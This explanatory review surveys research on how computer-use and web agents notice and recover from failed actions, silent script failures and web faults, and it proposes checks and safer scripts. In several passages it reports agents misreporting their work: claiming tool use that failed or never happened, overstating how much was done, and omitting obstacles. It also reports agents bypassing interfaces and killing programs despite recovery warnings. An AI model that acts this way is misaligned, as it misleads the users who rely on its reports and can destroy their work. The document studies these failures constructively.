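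When a script fails silently, the agent usually doesn't recover because it doesn't notice the failure. If it notices only 5% of silent failures, it recovers from about 2% of them, and even perfect diagnosis and repair would raise that only to 5%. Some experiments tell the agent that something is wrong, so it doesn't have to notice the failure itself. The agent with the 21% recovery rate would score 42% on such a test ($0.6 \times 0.7$), twice its real rate.

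The recovery rate leaves out honest reporting because such reporting matters most when the repair fails. This agent notices 50% of its failures and repairs 21% of all failures, which leaves 29% that it notices but doesn't fix. If it reports that 15 claims are still pending, the user can approve them in a few minutes. When it hasn't noticed a failure, it can only report what it didn't check.

An agent can also wrongly conclude that an action failed, as the WeaveBench agent did after correctly editing a Word document.

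### How much effort goes into repair

*OSWorld 2.0* divided its agents' runs into five-step windows and sorted the activity into 15 categories. The most common were locating things on the screen (15.5%), working out how tools behave (13.8%) and extracting information (12.8%). Verification made up 9.8%. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% for every model. Claude Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and roughly 3% on repair, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent close to 3% on each, and MiniMax M3, which spent the most, stayed below 5% on each.

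Spending a small share of steps on recovery doesn't prove that agents recover badly. One agent might recover completely after spending 2 of its 100 steps finding and approving the missing claims, while another might spend 40 rerunning a broken script and recover nothing. An agent that makes few mistakes also has little to repair. Even a small share of a long run can be enough to fix a good deal. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when it could take only one action at a time, and 5% of that is about 16 steps.

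The low share is more worrying because both agents had plenty left to repair. GPT-5.5 fully completed only 13.0% of the tasks, and Opus 4.7 only 13.9% when it could take one action at a time. These scores don't show whether an agent missed the error, misunderstood it, or ran out of steps while fixing it.

In some runs the agents noticed a problem but carried on with the same plan. The purchase-order task, for example, includes chat messages that change the rules while the agent is working. Agents often didn't fully repair an early decision about an order after seeing later evidence. The team doesn't count how often this happened.

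The team also examined how GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 dealt with obstacles. Across 216 runs, the models bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application state in about 14%. The team does not report how often agents went back to clicking after code had failed.

Agents can cause new damage when they try to get past an obstacle. In one run, an agent met an unexpected prompt in LibreOffice, repeatedly killed the program and ignored its document recovery warnings. Killing the program this way might clear the prompt, but it can also discard unsaved work.

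### Going back to an earlier state

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, October 2026) presents ReTRACE, the most detailed experiment on recovery. The experiment measured whether computer-use agents can return to the state just before a mistake.

The researchers started with runs in which an agent had completed a task on OSWorld or a similar Windows benchmark, WindowsAgentArena. They replayed each run's actions three times and kept the run only if it succeeded every time, so that luck and timing wouldn't affect the results. Then they replayed the run up to a chosen step and had the same model deliberately make mistakes, usually for one step, or for up to five in a harder version. The agent then took over and had a limited number of steps to recover.

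To judge the result, Bang and colleagues replayed the rest of the original run. Let $s_k$ be the state before the mistake, $\hat{s}$ the state in which the agent ends up, and $a_k, \ldots, a_T$ the original actions from that point on. The recovery counts as a success only if

$$\Phi(\text{replay of } a_k, \ldots, a_T \text{ from } \hat{s}) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{sim}(\hat{o}, o_k) \geq 0.99,$$

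where $\Phi$ is the benchmark's own check of the finished task, and sim measures how closely the screenshot of $\hat{s}$ matches the screenshot of $s_k$. The replay can catch damage that a screenshot misses, such as a change to a hidden settings file.

Bang and colleagues also had people judge cases where this method disagreed with a simpler one. The annotators sided with this method in 82% of its disagreements with replay alone and 63% of those with screenshots alone, but only 54% of those with a GPT-5.4 judge. It may therefore be little better than using a strong model as the judge.

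When left to continue on their own, the agents rarely returned to the earlier state. Within two steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.0% of the OSWorld cases, GPT-5.4 in 17.9% and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B in 12.0%. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained specifically for computer use, almost never did. Its average is below 1% according to the paper's text, but 0.86% to 2.00%, depending on the step limit, in a table covering three samples of cases.

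When Bang and colleagues told the agents to restore the earlier state and showed them a screenshot of it, success rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points. They conclude that agents have some ability to recover but don't use it in normal work.

Part of this gap may come from the definition of success. An agent left to itself is still trying to finish the original task and hasn't been told to go back. Suppose the deliberate mistake puts a heading in bold. A sensible agent turns the bold off and continues the task. When its steps run out, the screen no longer matches the earlier screenshot, so the test counts a failed recovery even though the agent fixed the mistake.

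The effect of the step limit fits this explanation. Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 27.0% with a limit of two steps to 6.4% with a limit of ten, and the rates for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B fell to about 5%. More steps shouldn't make an agent worse at undoing a mistake, but they let it move further from the state the test checks for. The low rates therefore show that agents seldom return to that state and stop there, which is a less serious failing than never correcting their mistakes.

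The higher rates under instruction likely overstate how often agents would recover in ordinary use, where they would have to notice the mistake and work out which earlier state to restore without an instruction or a screenshot to guide them.

Instructions helped EvoCUA-32B much less on OSWorld. Under four combinations of settings, it restored the earlier state in 0% to 4.4% of the short OSWorld cases, compared with 14% to 20% on Windows. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens a model's ability to go back, but they didn't test this by training the same model with and without examples of recovery.

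### Recovery during whole tasks

Bang and colleagues then added recovery to complete OSWorld tasks. A separate model, Qwen3.6-Plus, watched each step, decided when the agent had gone wrong and chose the point to return to. The agent had up to ten steps to restore that state before it continued. These are the percentages of tasks completed, with the variation across two runs:

| | Without recovery | With recovery | Change in points |
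|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27 ± 0.70 | 71.81 ± 1.51 | +1.54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76 ± 0.64 | 41.56 ± 4.14 | +2.80 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25 ± 1.55 | 15.74 ± 0.65 | −1.51 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88 ± 4.39 | 51.55 ± 2.54 | −3.33 |

Two models gained and two lost, but the changes are about as large as the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that recovery helps some models and hurts others. The gain was clearer in a separate test with three runs per setting, where Qwen3.5-9B rose from 39.4% to 44.3% when its recovery instructions included the record of its actions up to the target state. The other versions of the instructions added only 0.8 to 1.7 points.

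A bad recovery could plausibly make things worse, because the agent may continue from a state it has misunderstood. In one example, the agent had to change the font throughout a document. After the attempted recovery, a terminal window covered the document and the font menu was no longer visible. The agent scrolled down to look for Times New Roman as if the menu were still open.

EvoCUA-32B can hardly return to an earlier state by itself, but it benefited when the researchers restored one for it. They took 83 of its failed runs and let it try again, either from the start of the task or from a point partway through. With the same number of attempts, it succeeded more often from partway through, and the advantage was largest when it had only a few attempts.

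ReTRACE tests mistakes in a graphical interface, not broken scripts. It also includes few web tasks. Only 5 of the 120 short OSWorld cases for Sonnet 4.6 were Chrome tasks, and none of the short cases for EvoCUA-32B were, although some tasks that span several applications may use a browser.

A failed script could be harder to reverse than a bad click. Ctrl+Z may undo the last edit in a document, but it won't undo 25 claim approvals that a script has submitted to a company's server. The script could also be easier to reverse if it kept a list of the claims it changed and the portal lets users withdraw approvals.

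### Faults on websites

Visible faults can stop a web agent too, if it responds to them badly. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) placed a program between web agents and the sites they used. The program could delay a page, replace it with an error message or withhold some of its JavaScript. The researchers expected a capable agent to reload the page and carry on, as a person would.

On 660 WebArena tasks, the GPT-4o agent's success rate fell from 12.4% to 3.7% with network errors and to 5.3% with server errors. The agent averaged 12.6 steps per task without a fault and only about three with one, which suggests that it often gave up early. The error was visible on the page, so the agent's difficulty was in choosing how to respond.

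Adding an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error raised the agent's success rate on WebArena to 7.1% with network errors and 9.0% with server errors. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, it raised the success rate with network errors from 2% to 41%, close to the normal 42%. It didn't help with network errors on REAL, a set of 112 tasks on imitation websites, where the agent solved about five tasks without the instruction and four with it.

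Delayed JavaScript is harder to spot, because the page appears but some images or buttons may be missing or broken. In the REAL tests, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times, while GPT-OSS, a smaller model that can't see screenshots, did so 15 times. Kara and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-OSS's lack of screenshots and its limited ability. An agent that reads only its script's printed output would also lack these visual clues. These models are old, and current agents may handle such faults much better.

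A more recent study, *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), let agents change their plan when they got stuck. It tested three small, cheap models on 104 tasks on live websites. Each model divided a task into subgoals and attempted them one at a time, and a language model judged whether each subgoal's postcondition was met. If a subgoal kept failing, the agent could revise its plan once, either continuing from the last successful subgoal or starting over.

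After one round of replanning, the main model, GPT-5 nano, completed substantially more subgoals and succeeded substantially more often overall, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little. The new plans matched human plans less closely than the old ones, but the agent carried them out more successfully. Aghzal and colleagues attribute this to what the agent had learned about the site from its earlier attempt.

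Here too, the judge triggered the new plan, so the agent didn't have to detect the failure alone. GPT-5 nano often seemed not to detect that its actions weren't working. The page didn't change after 34.2% of its actions, and 10.4% of its failures came from repeating the same action more than three times.

When stuck, the agents often ran a Google search or jumped straight to a web address. This sometimes got them out of a dead end, but 32.0% of GPT-5 nano's jumps led to addresses that didn't exist. Guessing an address is also a small shortcut, but the study doesn't report how often the agent went back to the site's own links after a bad guess.

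In an early experiment, *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, February 2025) tested more directly whether agents notice when an action fails. The researchers blocked one action by an agent working in a code editor. The next screenshot clearly showed that nothing had changed, but the models continued as if the action had worked. The paper gives no figures for this test, and the models it used, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now far behind the best.

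The newer BreakingWeb results also suggest that agents often miss failures that come with no error message. But agents still passed about a third of the tasks in which a fault mainly tested whether they checked their results, so they evidently catch some of these failures.

### Commands that fail with an error

Agents seem to recover much better in programming. Anthropic graded Claude models on more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, partly on whether they tried something different when an approach failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 quickly changed its approach when commands failed, file paths didn't exist or tools returned errors. It did much better on this measure than Sonnet 4.5 and about as well as Claude Opus 4.6.

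This is evidence that agents can sometimes recover. A missing path is the easiest kind of failure to notice, though, because it normally produces an error message right away. A script that crashes partway through the expense claims would also give the agent an error message.

Some of the coding results do involve hidden problems. Sonnet 4.6 consistently ran tests and read files back after changing them. When it reviewed code with subtle bugs, it caught failures that the existing tests had missed. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 better than Opus 4.5 at catching bugs in code that passed its tests, including a bug that silently cut off data while moving it between systems. Models can look for silent failures, at least when they have files to read and tests to run. An expense portal may offer neither, so the agent has to think of its own check, such as requesting the list of claims that are still pending.

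Opus 4.6 was also better than Opus 4.5 at finding the causes of failures. In scenarios where the user blamed a slow DNS update but the real problem was a wrong database address in a settings file, Opus 4.6 was more likely to investigate instead of accepting the user's theory and trying again. Sonnet 4.6 could still be misled by notes in the code, such as a file describing a "bug investigation" that reached nonsensical conclusions.

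These skills may not carry over fully to websites. Anthropic designed the scenarios itself and used another Claude model to grade the Opus 4.6 runs. It also found that many of Sonnet 4.6's good safety traits were somewhat weaker when it operated a graphical interface. This is a reason not to assume that a model behaves the same way in a browser as in a code editor, though the finding isn't about recovery.

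### What a direct test would look like

None of these studies breaks an agent's own script partway through a web task and measures whether the agent returns to the interface, so the claim that agents recover poorly from failed shortcuts rests on indirect evidence. The coding results are encouraging and most of the GUI results are not, but the tests also differ in the models, the tools and how visible the failures are, any of which could explain the gap.

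A direct test could use the expense portal. The agent would be able to click and run code. Once it wrote a script to approve the claims, the researchers would make the server ignore half of the approvals. In one version, the server would return an error for each approval it ignored. In another, it would return the usual 200 status code, which signals success. The researchers would also test both faults on an agent that approves the claims by clicking.

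If agents recovered from visible errors in both clicking and scripts but missed most silent ones, their main problem would be noticing failures. Scripts would then matter mainly because more of their failures are silent. If agents also did worse after visible script errors than after visible clicking errors, something about working through code would be hindering recovery.

The researchers shouldn't count an agent as successful only when it returns to the interface. Sometimes repairing the script is quicker and safer, and sometimes the agent should stop and ask. They would need to record whether the agent checked for remaining claims, what it tried next, the final state of all 40 claims and what it told the user.

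### Telling the user what went wrong

A user can often fix what the agent couldn't, but only if the agent reports the problem. During the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review several hundred thousand transcripts, and misrepresenting tool results was among the most common concerning behaviours it found. In at least a few cases, Opus 4.6 claimed to have used tools that had failed or that it had never called. It also sometimes declared a programming task complete because some of the tests had passed.

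A similar review of Sonnet 4.6 found that earlier versions of the model had sometimes ignored or misrepresented tool failures. Anthropic cautions that the observations from training largely reflect behaviour that was still changing, so they can't show how often the released models do this.

Evidence from a trial with outside users is mixed. In January 2026, Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 in conversations that users had rated or flagged. Opus 4.6 more often misstated how much of the work it had completed, for example by not mentioning that part of the result was only a mock-up. Anthropic also had both models write new responses in conversations where older Claude models had behaved badly, and there Opus 4.6 misstated its progress less often than Opus 4.5. Both tests used conversations that users had picked out, so neither measures how often this happens in ordinary use.

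*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports a related problem in these newer models. In two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

An agent's report can be true and still leave out an obstacle. In the expense task, the agent could truthfully write, "I ran the approval script and it finished without errors." But if it has since seen that 15 claims are still pending, it needs to tell the user that first.

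## Ways to catch and repair failed scripts

The easiest remedy is a few lines in the prompt that tell the agent when it may use code, since this applies before the agent writes any script. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), from Huawei's openJiuwen team, describes a desktop agent with such a rule. It uses code when the result belongs in a file, and the interface when an open application has to hold the result. An agent that followed this rule wouldn't edit a document on disk while a word processor still displayed the old copy.

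Some models obey such rules better than others. In Anthropic's GUI test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 readily stopped using workarounds when a prompt discouraged them, but Opus 4.6 did not. A developer who needs more certainty can enforce limits in software. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) recommends blocking clicks on elements whose labels include words such as "refund" or "delete" unless the user has confirmed the action. But a click filter can't stop a script that calls the server directly, so an agent with a code tool would also need a filter on its requests.

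The Huawei agent also makes a read-only pass before its first action to check that the files and applications named in the task exist. It can declare the task impossible at this point, but only with evidence. This check takes some extra model calls and could help with tasks like the missing email, where an agent otherwise makes up what it can't find.

### Prepared actions instead of improvised scripts

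Developers can also give the agent tested actions so it improvises less code. In a position paper, Jiang and colleagues propose "web verbs", functions with fixed input and output types that each perform one operation on a website. A verb may use an API call or a browser script. For the expense portal, a verb called `approveClaim` could take a claim number, require a receipt before running, and confirm the stored status afterward. If it failed, it would return a structured error, and the agent could choose another verb or go back to clicking.

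Jiang and colleagues wrote verbs for more than ten websites and tried over 100 complex tasks, all of which succeeded. They describe two in detail and compare them with an ordinary browser agent's attempts. In one, the user wanted hotels in Anchorage ranked by their total distance to several museums. The browser agent put the museums into a single route and used its length, which gave a plausible ranking but not the one the user had asked for. With verbs, the agent wrote a loop that added up the distances from each hotel to each museum. These examples show how verbs can help, but not how often verbs fail when a site changes or returns bad data.

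Fixed types don't prevent silent failures either. One of the paper's own verbs, the Google Maps script, returns "N/A" when it finds no directions. The declared type is text, so "N/A" would pass a type check. A verb that returned only the first 25 pending claims would cause the same error in a loop as the portal's API did.

Someone has to build these verbs for each site and repair them when the site changes. Jiang and colleagues accept that verbs won't cover the whole web at first, but they argue that many tasks use the same few operations, such as searching or checking out, and that outside developers could write verbs much as they write browser extensions. They also want websites to give important elements permanent identifiers, so that a redesign doesn't break the verbs.

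That reply is more convincing for Amazon than for one company's expense portal, because outside volunteers can't log in to the portal. The company may find a verb worth maintaining if it approves claims every week, but probably not for a single batch of 40.

*ASIL* (Xie and Chen, 2026) built a similar layer for 15 applications, most of them desktop programs. Instead of a screenshot, the agent gets a structured description of the software's state. It replies with an action such as setting a value, and the next description shows whether the value changed. On 380 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% this way and 6.6% with screenshots and clicks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.2% and 26.6%. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the ASIL prompts included hints taken from the scoring program. Without the hints, GPT-5.4 dropped from 29 successes to 26 on a sample of 30 tasks, so the hints probably explain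 little of the gap.

A smaller test is more useful for choosing between prepared actions and improvised code. Xie and Chen compared ASIL with the existing programming interfaces of two applications, this time without hints. On 60 LibreOffice tasks, ASIL scored 28 to 38 points higher than LibreOffice's own interface, which offers many low-level functions. On 20 tasks in the diagram program draw.io, which has an interface made for agents, ASIL tied with that interface when the model was GPT-5.4 and scored lower when it was Sonnet 4.6. A new layer may therefore add little where a good interface already exists.

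Models can help build these connections. GPT-5.4 took 24.8 seconds to turn a 97-line API description for Gitea, a code-hosting program, into a working connection with two actions. People still had to find and review the interface and write any special connections. The method also needs files, scripting or a service it can access, so it can't be used with some closed software.

### Turning silent failures into visible ones

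A small change in how an agent specifies an action can make a mistake visible. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to insert text after line 12. If the file has changed, the text goes in the wrong place without an error. If the agent instead quotes the passage it wants to replace, an outdated quotation matches nothing, and the edit fails without changing the file. Such checks sometimes reject valid actions, but the agent can recover from a rejection.

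Vardanyan's agent does something similar on web pages. Each element's number includes the version of the page on which the agent saw it, so a click based on an old version fails instead of clicking whichever element now has that number. An approval script could likewise compare each claim's current amount with the amount the agent first read.

Other checks come after the action. In *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), a web agent records the effect it expects from each step, compares it with what happened, and replans if they differ. The Huawei agent is told whether each click or other desktop action succeeded and, if it did, gets an updated picture of the window. It scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, 10.1 points above Anthropic's own agent with the same model. This checking is one of its three main mechanisms, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy or raised cost.

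However, its shell commands return no such mark. The agent has a tool for reading saved files back from disk, but must choose to use it. Scripts therefore get no automatic check, even though their failures are the least likely to appear on the screen.

Checking the result of every action is also slow. Vardanyan tested GPT-5.1 on a form with 28 fields. Filling them one at a time took 38 tool calls and 245 seconds, while filling them in batches took 10 calls and 105 seconds. An agent that paused after each of 40 approvals would lose much of the time it saved by writing a script, so it makes more sense to check the first approval closely and then the whole batch at the end.

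### Checking before trying again

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) put a software layer between the agent and its tools to handle ambiguous replies, such as timeouts. After such a reply, the layer waits briefly and checks a postcondition, with a result of true, false or unknown. It repeats the request only if the result is false. Each request also carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeat and ignore it.

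The layer was tested with a small Gemini model in 300 simulated runs. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. The layer significantly reduced duplicate actions, but success rates stayed about the same. The comparison agent was also easy to beat, because it was instructed to retry failed calls without checking anything.

The published algorithm stops as soon as a reply reports success, without checking the postcondition, so the layer would accept a false 200 from the expense portal. To catch silent failures, it would also have to check the postcondition after apparent successes. Skyvern's helper function lacks the same check. Mansoor and colleagues point out that software can't work out a postcondition from an API call alone, so someone has to write one for each kind of task.

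### A safer script for 40 claims

In the expense example, the agent could write its own postcondition and follow this procedure:

1. Request every page of the pending list and save each claim's number and amount. Compare the total with the one on the portal. (One extra action.)
2. Run the script on one claim. (One extra action.)
3. Open that claim in the portal, check its status and read any notices. (One extra action.)
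4. Run the script on the other 39. (No extra action, since the original plan also had a main run.)
5. Request every page of the pending list again and compare it with the saved one. (One extra action.)
6. Look at the pending page in the portal, then tell the user which claims went through and which didn't. (One extra action.)

The script for steps 2 and 4 could look like this:

```
for each claim in batch:
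    now = GET /claims/{claim.id}
    if now.status is "approved":
        skip this claim
    if now.amount is not claim.amount or now.receipt is missing:
        add this claim to held, then skip it
    reply = POST /claims/{claim.id}/approve
            with key "approve-" + claim.id
    if reply.status is not 200:
        stop with an error
```

This script is safe to rerun because it skips claims that are already approved. If the portal supports idempotency keys, a repeated request does nothing even when the first one is still in progress. The key here depends only on the claim. Mansoor and colleagues include the time in theirs, so rerunning a script an hour later could produce a new key.

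At step 5, the only claims still pending should be those in `held` and any that colleagues have filed since step 1. Any other pending claim needs an explanation. If an approval is slow to appear, the agent should wait and check again before repeating any action.

The steps catch different mistakes. The trial run can expose a wrong address or a missing confirmation while only one claim is at risk, but it can't show that the list has a second page. The final request can find claims that the script missed, but it comes too late to stop a payment. Even with these steps, someone might change an amount between the script's check and its approval, and only the server can prevent that. The payment system might also reject an approval after the agent has finished.

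The procedure adds five actions, plus 40 small requests that the script makes by itself. The earlier calculation put the script at 9 actions plus a 5% chance of silent harm worth 4,000. Suppose that the checks prevent four out of five of these silent failures, so that the chance falls to 1%. The total is then

$$9 + 5 + 0.01 \times 4000 = 54,$$

compared with 209 without the checks and 120 for clicking, so the script is now the better choice. With these invented numbers, the five extra actions are worth taking whenever a silent failure would cost more than 125 actions.

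### Choosing a different route after an error

Once an action has visibly failed, the agent should not simply repeat it. Vardanyan's prompt begins "Never retry the same action twice", then instructs the agent to work out why the action failed and try a fundamentally different approach, such as another element or tool. If that fails too, the agent should reconsider the goal.

This prompt requires almost no extra resources and targets the repeated clicks and commands that use up many steps. Vardanyan's agent completed 45 of the 53 challenges in WebGames, a set of browser tests, while the best agent the benchmark's creators tested completed about half. But the two agents differ in many ways, and Vardanyan, who founded the company that makes his agent, doesn't test the prompt's effect separately.

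The rule needs two exceptions. Kara and colleagues found that reloading the page and trying again is often the right response to a temporary network error. When a button is blocked on purpose, an instruction to try a different tool could lead the agent to make an unapproved API call. The prompt would be safer if it told the agent to stop and ask when it can't tell whether the obstacle is deliberate.

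The Huawei agent instead does this with software that counts identical failures of the same desktop action, warns the model, and eventually refuses to run that action. This doesn't help with silent failures, because they produce no error to trigger it.

### Small corrections from a person

*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lets a person correct the agent partway through a task. It shows the agent's plan as a list of steps. The user can edit the steps, type a short instruction or draw on a screenshot to show where to click, and the system then revises only the remaining steps. It also proposes a repair without being asked if the agent keeps repeating actions and the screen doesn't change.

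To test it, they chose 38 OSWorld-Verified tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed in earlier published results. They first ran all of them without human help, and 26 ended in failure or only partial success. They then repeated those 26 with the paper's first author stepping in when needed. Of these, 23 improved, which is where the paper gets its figure of 88% "recoverable". This count includes any improvement:

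| Result without help | Tasks | Full success with help | Partial success with help | Still failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | 16 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 17 | 6 | 3 |

Of the 26 cases, 17 (65%) ended in full success, including only 7 of the 16 that had failed outright. The help amounted to about two interventions per task, each taking less than 30 seconds. Venkatesan and colleagues credit three of the repairs to the automatic detector alone.

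The paper describes the result as an upper bound, because an expert made the corrections. Some of the tasks might also have succeeded on a second try without help, since 12 of the 38 supposedly difficult tasks succeeded in the first unassisted run. A fair comparison would need an unassisted second run of the other 26.

The agent worked from screenshots, and only four of the 26 cases were browser tasks, all fully successful. A person watching the screen can easily spot a click on the wrong menu, but would probably not notice that a script had skipped the second page of a list unless the system showed what the script had changed. The plan's completed steps cannot be changed, so undoing 25 wrong approvals would require new steps. Two of the three tasks that still failed began with a planning error that spread through later steps. A failed script could cause similar trouble if the agent builds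 on its result before anyone notices.

### Training one model to click and code

The last remedy is to train the model itself, which takes the most resources but needs no helper at run time. Yang and colleagues did this for OS-Helix, which mixes GUI actions and code. They generated tasks by combining desktop programs with real files, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt the tasks, and kept about 31,000 samples from successful attempts. They trained the smaller Qwen3.5-27B model to imitate these samples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning in live desktops, where the only reward was the score for the final state.

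These are its success rates on 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks:

| Version of the model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original, with GUI and code | 46.5% |
| After imitation, with code switched off | 52.1% |
| After imitation, with GUI and code | 62.8% |
| After standard reinforcement learning as well | 60.5% |
| After reinforcement learning with equal weight per step | 66.4% |

Most of the gain came from imitation. Reinforcement learning without it reached only 48.2%. With the standard method, 40.0% of actions were code, compared with 26.1% when every step had equal weight. Giving a model a code tool without training can hurt performance, as it did for an older Qwen model that fell from 34.2% to 32.7%.

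All these figures measure success, and Yang and colleagues don't report a recovery rate. The closest evidence is their manual review of 30 runs on tasks that involved several applications. In 22 of them, the agent used code to check or repair something it had done in the GUI, or the other way round. The review counts checks and repairs together and doesn't show how many errors the agent missed. The runs were also chosen as representative examples, so they can't give a rate for the whole benchmark.

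One published example shows the kind of recovery that a silent script failure needs. The agent used code to make a chart of sales and costs, looked at the chart in the spreadsheet program, saw that the costs were missing and fixed the mistake with more code. Unlike the agents that Bang and colleagues told to restore an earlier state, this one found the problem by itself.

In another example, switching between the GUI and code caused the damage. The agent made a correct edit to a presentation in the GUI but didn't save it. It then used code to edit and save the file on disk, which didn't include the first edit. When it returned to the GUI, it assumed that everything was saved, chose "Don't Save" and lost the first edit.

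The training also gave the model little practice at stopping, because Yang and colleagues generated only achievable tasks. About 10% of the tasks in OSWorld are impossible, at least through the GUI. On impossible tasks, the model often kept going until it ran out of steps.
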